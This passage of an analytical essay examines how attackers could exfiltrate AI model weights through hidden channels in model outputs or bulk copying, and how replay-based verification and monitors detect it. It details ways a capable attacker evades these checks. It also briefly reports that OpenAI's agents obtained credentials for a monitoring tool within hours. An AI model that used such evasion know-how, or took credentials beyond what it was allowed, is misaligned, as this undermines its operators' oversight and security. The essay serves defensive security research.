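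On a leaking server, the score reaches 200 after about 120 answers. A defender who can accept a 5% chance of a false alarm could set the threshold at 20 and would need only about 70 answers. But if the excess is a tenth as large, with the leak raising the share of answers with the sign from 10% to just 11%, even a score designed for that leak needs almost 10,000 answers to reach 200, about eighty times the original 120.

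### The square-root law

In every row of the table, the amount leaked is 15 GB times the square root of the number of days, apart from rounding. Researchers who study hidden messages have found the same relationship in several settings and call it the square-root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* applies it to steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary-looking data such as pictures. Under the right conditions, the amount someone can safely hide in a picture should be proportional to the square root of the picture's size.

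Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a version for radio. A sender transmits a weak signal to a receiver while a watcher tries to tell whether there is any signal in the background noise. The watcher can raise a false alarm or miss a real transmission, and if the watcher guesses at random, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to 1. Bash and colleagues show that the sender can keep this total as close to 1 as desired while sending an amount of data that grows with the square root of the number of transmissions. If the amount grows any faster, then in the long run either the watcher will almost certainly detect the signal or the receiver won't be able to read the message reliably.

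The law follows from the way evidence adds up. Let *δ* be the power of the hidden signal in each of *n* transmissions. When *δ* is small, one transmission gives the watcher evidence proportional to *δ*², so all of them together give

evidence ∝ *n* × *δ*².

To keep this below a fixed limit, the sender has to keep *δ* proportional to 1/√*n*. The amount of hidden data is proportional to *n* × *δ*, so it grows as √*n*. If total traffic grows a hundredfold, the sender can hide only ten times as much data.

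A thief who wanted 500 GB from the server in the example would have to spread the theft over about 1,100 days, or three years, to stay below the alarm threshold. But the time grows with the square of the amount stolen, so compression helps a thief far more here than it does against a fixed cap. A copy 16 times smaller would take 1/256 of the time, or just over four days.

### When the law doesn't hold

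The law limits the thief only if the watcher knows exactly what normal traffic looks like. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) lists several results in which the sender can hide data at a constant rate because the watcher is uncertain about the background noise. The total amount of hidden data then grows in proportion to traffic.

The same thing happens in the server example if the defender doesn't know the true average. Suppose the defender knows only that normal traffic averages between 100 and 105 GB a day. If the true average is 100 GB, a thief can add 5 GB a day and the total will still look normal, however long the defender watches. The thief then has 500 GB after 100 days instead of after 1,100 days. An AI company that keeps gaining customers and releasing new models may easily be uncertain about its average traffic by 5%.

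*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the law to many other kinds of channel, but only those where a sender can't imitate silence by mixing other signals. If a mixture of signals looks exactly like silence, the watcher has nothing to detect. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, in which a sender with enough secret key can hide data at a constant rate in the timing of items leaving a queue.

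Sender and receiver normally also need to share a secret beforehand, which is no obstacle to a thief who controls the compromised server and also receives the data. The square root law describes how the amount of hidden data grows over a very long time, and it doesn't translate directly into gigabytes. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, treats one version of the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect hiding methods, and it's safer to use it that way for weights too.

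### The exit that has to stay open

The model's answers have to leave the network, and the square-root law may not limit how much stolen data a thief can hide in them.

According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, perfect hiding would let the amount of hidden data grow in proportion to traffic, but nobody is likely to achieve it with complex data such as digital media. Neither the person hiding the message nor the watcher knows precisely how ordinary pictures vary. A language model, however, calculates the probability of every possible next token. A thief who controls the server can read those probabilities, and so knows exactly what an ordinary answer should look like.

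*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg and colleagues, cites a 2002 proof by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. The proof shows that if standard cryptography works, then for any practical test of the text there is a way to hide data that triggers the test hardly more often than honest text does. That method may need an impractical amount of computing, but the defender still can't rely on text statistics alone. The paper also describes two filters that need little computing, one for long strings of digits and similar patterns, and one for text to which a second language model assigns low probability. Both are worth having against a clumsy thief, but a capable one can get past them.

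### Replaying an answer

Unlike someone watching radio signals, the company can find out which answer the server should have given. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same random numbers, so rerunning the same model with the same request, settings and seed should produce the same answer.

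Rinberg and colleagues use this to check answers in four steps.

1. A gateway logs every request and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model and its code.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. For each position in an answer, the trusted server works out which token the seed should have produced and compares it with the token that was sent.
4. Staff investigate if the differences exceed a set limit.

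Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the trusted server already has the whole answer and can calculate the probabilities at every position in a single pass. The server also bases each comparison on the text that was actually sent, so one different token doesn't make all the later comparisons unreliable.

The company can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of containing at least a hundred. These numbers depend on the share of messages that carry stolen data and hardly at all on total traffic. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes would have to check only about one message in 40,000 for the larger sample. But if the thief used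 only one message in a million, the company would need a sample of 4.6 million to be 99% sure of including one.

### Why honest answers don't match exactly

A replay can't reliably expose every change to an answer, because computers don't always do the same sum in the same way. They round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Usually the answer stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

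Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by sending the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, the text continued in only one way, and at most of the others it continued in two. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama model on hardware they controlled, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation, so most of the variation in the first experiment probably came from the conditions under which OpenAI ran its model.

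The trusted server has to accept mismatches at near-ties, because treating every mismatch as theft would constantly flag honest servers. A thief can use some of those near-ties to leak data. A company can therefore make theft harder by making its own computing more consistent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave fewer positions where two different tokens are both acceptable.

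### How much can still leak?

Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the trusted server would accept at each position in an answer. If it accepts only one, a thief can't send any data there, and if it accepts two, the thief can send at most one bit. Adding up these limits over the whole answer gives a maximum that applies to any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens.

The test covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 requests from a public collection of conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so stealing a given amount of data would take more than 200 times as long.

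The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can fill the answers with anything. In an appendix, Rinberg and colleagues put the capacity without a check at about 16 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. But a thief who has to get past even the simple filters must send plausible text, which carries much less than 16 bits per token, so the slowdown would be well below 200-fold.

The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The abstract says below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions says 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts show the rate in percent, so 0.01% is more likely to be right. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. At 1%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average, but at 0.01% only one such answer in twenty would contain any. Even at the lower rate, a service that checked 100 billion tokens a day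 would get ten million false flags a day, so it would still face Axelsson's problem.

The units in the paper's main example also need correcting. Rinberg and colleagues write that a thief with "1000Gb of traffic per day" would need about one day to steal a 1 TB model without the check and more than 200 days with it. "Gb" usually stands for gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and more than four years with it. The example works only if they meant gigabytes, a reading supported by their assumption elsewhere of a terabyte of text a day. The 200-day estimate is also for a full-size copy, and a thief who shrank the model 16-fold would need less than two weeks even with the check.

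Like a low cap on outgoing data, the check makes *T* longer in the inequality *D* + *R* < *T*, at least for a thief who wants to avoid detection. A thief who leaks data faster risks being detected sooner, which would shorten *D*.

### What the company has to trust

The maximum holds only if the thief can't interfere with the check. The log has to include every answer that leaves, and the thief must not be able to change it. The thief also mustn't know which answers the trusted server will pick to check, or they would put all the stolen data in the others. The seeds have to come from a source the thief can't influence, or the guarantees would be much weaker.

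A thief who has taken over an inference server may be able to take over the trusted server as well. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the trusted server on separate hardware with simple code and almost no outside connection, which is practical because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the model, so if it is less secure than the inference servers, it gives the thief another place to steal the weights from.

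The check covers only the tokens in the answers, so it would miss a thief who sends data through the timing of messages, copies weights from a developer's laptop or carries off a disk. Common ways of speeding up a model also complicate the replay, and some may increase the number of tokens the check accepts at each position.

Somebody has apparently tried the scheme in real-world settings, since Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for insights from implementing it there. They don't report how well it worked.

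### Adding up mismatches

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how a company should combine evidence from many tokens and answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose using a running score in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

Only counting the answers that contain a mismatch would hardly help, because between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one in the paper's tests on four open-weight models. But harmless mismatches are far more common where the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Where they were closest, 10% to 40% of tokens didn't match, compared with less than 0.1% where one token had a wide lead. A mismatch where the leading tokens weren't close is therefore much more suspicious.

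Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set seven thresholds for how wide the lead has to be and keep a separate score for each. They first measure how often harmless answers contain a mismatch above each threshold. After every new answer, each score rises if the answer contains a mismatch above its threshold, and otherwise falls or stays the same. The size of the change depends on the results so far. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By Ville's result, the chance that this ever happens on harmless traffic is at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the harmless rates limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, even if the monitor runs forever.

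They tested the method against two simulated attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which changes will look harmless on replay. Against this attacker the alarm always went off, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. There were no false alarms.

The stronger attacker knows the seed and can limit its changes to positions where harmless mismatches are common. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this attacker at three speeds on each model. The table shows the number of hidden bits per token and the share of tests in which the alarm went off within 250 answers.

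| Model | Slowest leak | Medium leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |

The monitor nearly always missed the attacker on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They had three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two models, including more at positions that weren't close, so the attacker was harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

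They also compared their monitor with an alarm that goes off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classes as dangerous. That alarm went off in at least 98% of the tests on harmless traffic and never caught the weaker attacker. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues didn't propose using their rule this way, but it helps us estimate their rule's false-alarm rate. On the Llama model, the result for harmless traffic is about what we would expect if four of the 250 answers each contained one flagged token, or one in 13,000 tokens. That rate is close to 0.01% and far below 1%.

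### How far 250 answers can take us

In the fastest test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker sent about 70,000 tokens without setting off the alarm. At 0.03 bits per token, those tokens carried fewer than 300 bytes of stolen data. A tiny leak can therefore go unnoticed for a short time, but stealing a model's weights would take billions of times as long.

A longer test might catch the attacker, or it might never gather enough evidence. The monitor raises an alarm only when suspicious mismatches are more frequent than its upper estimate for harmless traffic, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues based that estimate on just 125 answers per model. Even if none of the 125 contained a certain kind of mismatch, their method must allow for up to 5.6% of harmless answers containing one. An attacker who stays below that level could continue indefinitely, just as the thief in the server example could add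 5 GB a day to an uncertain average. If 12,500 harmless answers contained no such mismatch, the allowance would fall to 0.06%. An AI company could collect that many answers very quickly, so the results probably understate what a well-prepared defender could do.

Other features of the tests may make the monitor look better than it is. The servers handled one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once and would probably have more harmless mismatches. The 1,000 tests of each setting drew on the same 250 answers in different combinations, so they aren't 1,000 independent trials. The limit on false alarms holds only if the model, the equipment and the mix of requests haven't changed since the company measured the rates of harmless mismatches. After each change, the company would have to measure again, at a time when it was sure that nobody had compromised the server.

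### What 0.03 bits per token means for 500 GB

Suppose a thief could leak 0.03 bits per token forever without setting off an alarm. A 500 GB copy contains 4 trillion bits, so the thief would need

4 × 10¹² ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

Sam Altman put OpenAI's output at 100 billion words a day, which is about 133 billion tokens if a token is three quarters of a word. At that rate, the theft would take about 1,000 days if the thief could use every answer the service sent and collect them all. If the thief received only one answer in 500, as in Brown and colleagues' example, it would take almost 1,400 years.

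| Answers the thief can use | 500 GB copy | Copy 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2.7 years | 2 months |
| one in 500 | about 1,400 years | about 86 years |

OpenAI's output has probably grown since Altman gave that figure, and with ten times as many tokens, all of these times would fall to a tenth. Even then, a thief who received one answer in 500 would need more than eight years to get the smaller copy. Limiting how many answers a thief can collect therefore matters as much as detecting hidden data in them. A company can help limit collection by verifying its customers' identities and watching for groups of linked accounts.

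A leak of 0.03 bits per token is enough to steal smaller secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or about thirty answers as long as those in the Qwen3-30B-A3B tests. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would only need to extract the key. A company that relies on checking answers therefore also has to keep the keys to its backups away from its inference servers.

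## How fast would detection and response have to be?

Incident statistics give detection times in days, while copying the weights may take anything from seconds to years. To compare the two, we need a formula for the chance that somebody notices a theft before the copy is complete.

### A constant chance per day

Brown and colleagues use the simplest such formula. They assume that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the thief every day. This chance per unit of time is called the detection hazard. The thief gets through one day unnoticed with probability 1 − *p*, and through all *T* days of the copy with probability

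(1 − *p*)^*T*.

The paper sets *p*, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1%, a guess it describes as highly situational. In its example of a text service, stealing a full copy of a 3.6 TB model takes about 6,000 days, and the thief has a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed. Stealing a copy 32 times smaller takes 188 days, which raises that chance to 83%.

We can replace the guess with a figure from incident records. If half of all intruders are still unnoticed after *m* days, then (1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.5. The chance that somebody notices the thief within *T* days is therefore

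1 − 0.5^(*T*/*m*).

The median dwell time works like a half-life. Mandiant's median for spies is 122 days, so half of their intrusions remain unnoticed after 122 days and a quarter after 244. The daily chance of detection is therefore 0.57%, almost six times the guess of 0.1%, which would give a median of 693 days.

| Copy time | Noticed if the median is 14 days | If it is 122 days | If it is 693 days |
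|---|---|---|---|
| 67 minutes | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 day | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 77% | 16% | 3% |
| 188 days | over 99.9% | 66% | 17% |

The choice of median matters a great deal for slow thefts. A copy that takes 188 days succeeds 83% of the time under Brown and colleagues' guess, but only 34% of the time if the median is 122 days. If the copy takes an hour or a day, the thief nearly always succeeds, whichever of these medians is used.

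By the same formula, a defender needs a median detection time of 0.3 × *T* to notice 90% of thefts within *T*. For a 67-minute copy, which is 500 GB at 1 Gbit/s, that is 20 minutes. Noticing 99% would take a median of 10 minutes. Mandiant's median for all intrusions is 14 days, a thousand times longer than 20 minutes. These targets also leave no time for a response.

### Is the chance really constant?

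Mandiant's distribution of dwell times does not fit a constant daily chance of detection. With the 2024 median of 11 days, a constant chance would leave about one intruder in 100,000 unnoticed after six months. The actual share was more than one in eight. Defenders found about 8% of the remaining intruders each day in the first week, but only about 0.3% a day among those who had lasted six months. Defenders probably find the careless intruders first, leaving the careful ones. Each intruder may still face a roughly constant chance of detection, but for the careful ones it is far lower than the overall median suggests.

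A more serious fault for weight theft is that the formula gives the same chance of detection to an intruder who reads a few emails as to one who sends out a terabyte. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for detection becoming more likely as an intruder does more. Taken literally, their formula implies that a thief should send everything as fast as the line allows.

A thief's best copying speed depends on how steeply the hazard, the chance of detection per unit of time, rises with the transfer rate. Suppose that the median detection time at 1 Gbit/s is 10 minutes, and ignore the response for now. A thief copying 500 GB then has a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 100 Mbit/s, the copy takes ten times as long. If the hazard also falls to a tenth, the thief's chance is still 1%, so slowing down doesn't help. But if the hazard falls with the square of the rate, as the evidence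 did for small hidden signals, it drops to a hundredth and the median detection time becomes almost 17 hours. The thief then has a 63% chance of finishing the 11-hour copy unnoticed.

### One hazard before the copy, another during it

A better model uses one hazard for the time the thief spends quietly inside the network and a higher one for the copying. Let *B* be the time inside before copying starts, *m*₁ the median detection time for a quiet intruder, and *m*₂ the median for an intruder who is copying. If the response takes *R*, the alarm has to come before the last *R* minutes of the copy. The chance of stopping the theft is then

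1 − 0.5^(*B*/*m*₁) × 0.5^((*T* − *R*)/*m*₂).

If the response to the 67-minute copy takes 10 minutes, the alarm has to come within the first 57 minutes. Counting only alarms during the copy, a median detection time of 10 minutes stops 98% of thefts, and a median of 4 hours stops 15%. The other columns add a week that the attacker spends inside the network before copying, which is about how long Mandiant's red teams need to reach their objectives.

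| Median detection time during the copy | Alarms during the copy only | Plus a week inside, 122-day median | Plus a week inside, 14-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.87 hours | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 15% | 18% | 40% |

If detection during the copy is slow, better detection before the copy starts helps a lot. But the last column assumes that a company finds a weight thief as quickly as it finds the average intruder, and the 122-day column is more realistic for a spy.

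The middle row uses the closest public figure for detection during copying. For its cases from November 2024 to October 2025, Sophos reports that exfiltration occurred 1.87 hours before detection, compared with a median of 2.7 hours a year earlier. The figure is a rough stand-in, since 84% of the cases involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and an AI company probably has better monitoring than most of them. On the other hand, ransomware probably alerted some of the victims to the theft, as in the previous year's cases.

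The two-hazard model still assumes that an alarm is possible from the first second. Software that adds up traffic at the end of each hour can't raise one that early. If a thief starts copying on the hour, the first total arrives after 60 minutes and leaves less than 7 minutes for the response.

The model also assumes that the monitoring works. At Equifax, traffic inspection had no chance of detecting the attackers until somebody renewed the certificate. In Picus's simulations, security tools blocked or reported at most about one data theft in five. If a company's tools could recognise only one weight theft in five, detecting and responding to those thefts in a median of 10 minutes would stop about 20% of all thefts instead of 98%. To stop many more, the company would have to make its tools recognise more thefts, because shortening the median further would barely raise that share.

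### Do the times in the 1-10-60 rule add up?

CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule could allow a total of either 71 or 60 minutes, because its wording is ambiguous. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) seems to present the three times as the lengths of successive stages, which add up to 71 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) gives them as limits "within" which each step should happen, so they could instead be deadlines counted from the start, for a total of 60 minutes.

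CrowdStrike's (2019) survey reports an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident, including 31 hours for containment after the first two steps. This supports adding the times for the three steps, so 71 minutes is a better reading than 60. Copying 500 GB at 1 Gbit/s takes about 67 minutes, so a 71-minute response would be about four minutes too late, while a 60-minute response would be almost seven minutes early.

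The rule can be too slow even for its own purpose, which is to stop an intruder on the first machine. CrowdStrike warns that if remediation takes an hour, Russian state hackers, who took an average of 19 minutes to break out in 2018, might already have done so. The rule is meant for intrusions that need human judgement. CrowdStrike says its software blocks ordinary malware without waiting for a person, while analysts look for intruders who use stolen logins and legitimate programs. A weight thief could well use these methods.

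### How long do responses take?

In the 2019 survey of 1,900 managers and security staff, only 5% said their organisation could meet all three parts of the rule. Taken separately, 11% said they could detect an intruder within a minute, 9% said they could investigate within ten minutes and 33% said they could contain an incident within an hour.

In a later survey of 2,200 people, CrowdStrike (2021) reports averages of 146 hours to detect an incident, 11 to investigate it and 16 to contain it. A CrowdStrike summary of the same survey counts the last two from detection, so *R* is about 27 hours. These are respondents' estimates, and CrowdStrike, which commissioned the survey, sells faster detection. The average containment time also fell from 31 hours to 16 in two years, while the average detection time rose from 117 hours to 146 in the second of those years. These shifts probably reflect guesswork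 as well as real changes.

A response time of *R* also limits how fast data can safely leave. Even if the alarm goes off with the first byte, the response has to finish before the copying does, so the outgoing rate has to stay below the size of the copy divided by *R*.

| Response after the alarm | Time | Sent meanwhile at 1 Gbit/s | Highest safe rate for a 500 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast human response | 10 minutes | 75 GB | 6.7 Gbit/s |
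| Investigation and containment under the 1-10-60 rule | 70 minutes | 525 GB | 950 Mbit/s |
| OpenAI's first attempts to stop its agents, July 2026 | 5.5 hours | 2.5 TB | 200 Mbit/s |
| Average in the 2021 survey | 27 hours | 12 TB | 41 Mbit/s |
| Target, 2013 | 15 days | 162 TB | 3 Mbit/s |

Professional services that monitor customers' networks can be much faster than the survey average. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, tested 11 of these services by imitating a Chinese hacking group called menuPass and a ransomware gang. According to CrowdStrike's *Fastest Mean Time to Detect. Highest Detection Coverage. The Leader in MDR*, its own service was the quickest, with a mean detection time of 4 minutes. The mean for SentinelOne, a competitor, was 47 minutes.

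The two companies disagree about what this measures. SentinelOne says that MITRE's "time to detect" is the time between detecting an attack and telling the customer, and that a very short time suggests nobody analysed the alert properly. SentinelOne had the slower result, so it has an interest in saying this, but other results from the test show that the concern is reasonable. Sophos sent the customer 24 emails in five days, while the other services averaged more than 120 and some sent over 300. A customer who receives 60 emails a day still has to find the important one, and that time should be counted in *R*.

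If an attacker copied 500 GB at 1 Gbit/s, 30 GB would be gone after 4 minutes and about 350 GB after 47. Both services would therefore leave time to cut the connection before the copy finished, if the customer acted immediately. But the services had agreed to take part in the test, so their analysts probably expected an attack. The test also covered only detection, so nobody had to decide whether to take a system offline.

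That decision often has to be made at night. Sophos found that 37% of the attacks it could time started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. local time for the victim, although those four hours are 17% of the day. An AI company should therefore measure its response time at 2 a.m. on a weekend, with the staff who would be on duty then.

### Letting software cut the connection

Software can respond faster than people. Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. CyberExperts (2026) describes an attack on the sales company QNET in which the software took 128 seconds to isolate an employee's machine. The attackers' next program never arrived, and they didn't reach another machine. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could send only 16 GB in 128 seconds. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attackers steal passwords and secure lasting access,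 but nobody can check that.

The software blocks activity only when it is more than 99.99% confident that an attack is under way. If that confidence is accurate, at most one block in 10,000 is a mistake. Because attacks are rare, this is much stricter than a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. With such a high threshold, however, the software may miss an unfamiliar theft or wait too long for more evidence.

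Microsoft's product wouldn't automatically isolate an inference server. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* quotes documentation stating that automatic isolation works only on employees' workstations. Servers and other critical machines get a more limited form of containment, presumably because isolating a server by mistake can stop a service for everyone rather than inconvenience one person.

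Attackers may also be able to exploit automatic blocking. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that an attacker could in some conditions use the new function to disable all user accounts. At an AI company, an attacker who learned what triggers a block could halt the service repeatedly until staff turned off the blocking software, and then start copying the weights.

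### What a false alarm may cost

Whether to block automatically depends on how often false alarms happen and how much each one costs. Suppose a false alarm that halts the whole service costs $1 million and losing the weights costs $100 million, somewhat more than the $78 million RAND cites for training GPT-4. If a thief tries once in ten years and only an automatic block would be fast enough to stop the theft, automatic blocking saves money as long as there are fewer than 100 false alarms in those ten years, an average of ten a year.

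This limit is hard to meet. Even the company that judged each of its 1,000 servers only once a day had one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. To get down to ten a year, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 judgments to about one in 36,500.

However, the company could isolate only the server that triggered the alarm instead of halting everything. If each mistake then costs a thousandth as much, the company can tolerate 10,000 false alarms a year, well above one a day. But a thief who controls a hundred servers can continue with the other 99, so the software also needs a rule for alarms on several servers at once.

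Slowing the connection is another option. Suppose a thief is copying 500 GB at 1 Gbit/s, and after ten minutes software flags the server as suspicious and cuts its outgoing rate to 10 Mbit/s. The thief already has 75 GB, but the other 425 GB would take almost four more days. Customers who use that server would get slower service, but analysts would have time to find out what was happening before anyone had to shut the server down.

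The loss from a theft may also be much larger than the cost of training, since a hostile state might use the weights to do harm. A larger loss justifies more false alarms, but staff who see the service stop every week for no reason will still want to disable the software, as Target's staff did.

Like a false alarm, a broken security device can interrupt legitimate traffic. Some encryption devices "fail closed", meaning that they stop all traffic when they break, whereas Equifax's inspection device let traffic through. Without spare devices, one fault in a device that fails closed could cut off a whole site. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open how to build in that spare capacity.

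### Minutes, weeks or months

The table gives the longest median detection time that would still stop 90% of thefts, for copies of different lengths. It counts only alarms raised during the copy.

| Copy time | 10-minute response | 1-hour response | 27-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes (1 TB at 10 Gbit/s) | 1 minute | too late | too late |
| 67 minutes (500 GB at 1 Gbit/s) | 17 minutes | 2 minutes | too late |
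| 11 hours (500 GB at 100 Mbit/s) | 3.3 hours | 3 hours | too late |
| 4.6 days (500 GB at 10 Mbit/s) | 33 hours | 33 hours | 25 hours |
| 46 days (500 GB at 1 Mbit/s) | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| 1 year (500 GB at 127 kbit/s) | 110 days | 110 days | 110 days |

If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold first, copying them takes just over four minutes instead of 67. A ten-minute response is then always too late, and even a one-minute response needs a median detection time of less than a minute.

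*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al.) similarly divides thefts into those that happen too fast for people to intervene, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years.

A very fast theft could be over within minutes. In the paper's example, 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 500 GB model, each server would send only 50 MB, so at 10 Mbit/s per server the whole copy would leave in 40 seconds. Nobody can investigate an alarm in that time, so the company has to notice the thief before the copying starts, let software block the transfer, or limit the bandwidth of the connection that all the servers share. Alarms that detect the preparation are especially valuable because preparation can take much longer than copying. In the hypothetical theft that began on a Monday, the thief spent six hours at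 the inference server before sending anything, which is long enough for a person to respond.

A copy that takes a few hours falls between the paper's first two settings. People can stop it only if somebody on duty is ready to act at once.

Ordinary incident response has its best chance against thefts that take days to weeks. With a 4.6-day copy, extending the response from ten minutes to 27 hours shortens the acceptable detection time only from 33 hours to 25. The company has time for an analyst to investigate and ask colleagues before cutting the connection. It still has to notice the transfer within about a day, and at 10 Mbit/s the stolen data may be a small part of the traffic. Detection matters more than the speed of response for these thefts, while for a 67-minute copy both have to be fast.

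**Months or more.** If a copy takes a year, the median dwell time for spies, 122 days, is almost good enough, and the constant-hazard formula gives an 87% chance of noticing the thief in time. But that figure is too optimistic for the best-hidden intruders. The BRICKSTORM intruders had a mean dwell time of 393 days, and if the hazard were constant, defenders would detect only about 61% of them within a year. A slow enough leak may also never stand out from normal traffic. The delay still helps the defender because the model ages. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a model stolen this slowly may have little value by the time the thief has all of it, although a state that wants the weights for research or weapons might still find an old model useful.

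### Can anyone rely on detection?

The case for monitoring is that a bulk copy should be easy to notice. Rinberg and colleagues argue that moving a lot of data quickly is easier to detect and respond to than moving it slowly. Brown and colleagues add that an inference server only takes in requests and sends out answers in a consistent format, so even simple inspection of its traffic should reveal anything unusual. But they also warn that the load on these servers normally varies so much that a thief's activity might go unnoticed.

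There is some evidence that constant monitoring speeds up detection. Sophos (2025) compared customers whose networks it was already monitoring with organisations that called it in to investigate. For attacks without ransomware, the median dwell time was 1 day for the monitored customers and 11.5 days for the others. If the copying took 4.6 days, and assuming a constant hazard of detection, defenders with a 1-day median would catch 96% of attempts before the copying finished, while those with an 11.5-day median would catch only 24%.

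The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Organisations may call for help because an intrusion has already gone badly, while a monitoring service also records minor intrusions that it stops early. Sophos also sells the monitoring. In the following year's cases, with ransomware included, the gap was much smaller, with medians of 2 and 5 days.

Relying on detection is hardest to justify when the thief works for a state. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a group could buy the same security products as its victim and practise until it no longer set them off. It could also attack the monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool within hours, without a state's resources.

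A defender can't simply apply a detection hazard from past cases to such an attacker, because the attacker partly controls it. Brown and colleagues justify their low daily figure by assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. The medians from incident records describe intruders who eventually made a mistake or had bad luck. Thiergart and colleagues therefore rely mainly on their hardware cap.

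Even Sophos, which sells detection, lists "Prevention still beats detection" among its main findings. But by prevention it means measures such as better login security, and its clients are mostly small companies attacked by criminals, so the finding is weak evidence about states and hardware caps.

A cap can also fail. Somebody might install it wrongly, leave another cable connected or carry a disk out of the building, and without monitoring the company might never find out, so the SL5 draft also requires companies to test whether data can get out. Each company sets its own schedule for these tests.

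Against a state, the argument for prevention is stronger than the argument for detection, because a low enough cap doesn't require the company to guess how well the attacker can hide. But a popular public service can rarely operate under a cap that low, so a company that sells access to its best model will have to rely partly on detection. Detection could work against criminals and less careful spies if the company tests its monitoring regularly and lets software block or slow suspicious transfers.

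A bandwidth cap that is too loose to prevent theft can still give defenders much more time to detect it. For a 500 GB model, a cap of 10 Mbit/s is about 80 times the rate at which a full copy would take a year, but it lengthens the copy from 67 minutes on a 1 Gbit/s line to 4.6 days. If response takes one hour, the acceptable median detection time rises from 2 minutes to 33 hours. If the thief also compresses the weights 16-fold, the copy takes about seven hours and the acceptable median falls to 1.8 hours. Sophos's mostly small clients came close to that, at 1.87 hours, although their thieves may have been sending data much faster and more noticeably.

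## What is still gained by discovering the theft afterwards?

Some thefts will be over before anyone can stop them, and the company will learn of them a day, a month or a year later. There are four arguments that learning of a theft this late is worth very little.

1. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice that anything happened.
2. The company can't cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a password.
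3. The thief can run, alter and copy the weights offline, out of the company's control.
4. If the thief works for a state, no court can punish them or get the weights back.

All four are largely true, but they have exceptions, and some of these help only a company that discovers the theft soon. If there were no exceptions, a company should spend its whole security budget on stopping the copy before it is complete.

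### Does a copy leave no trace?

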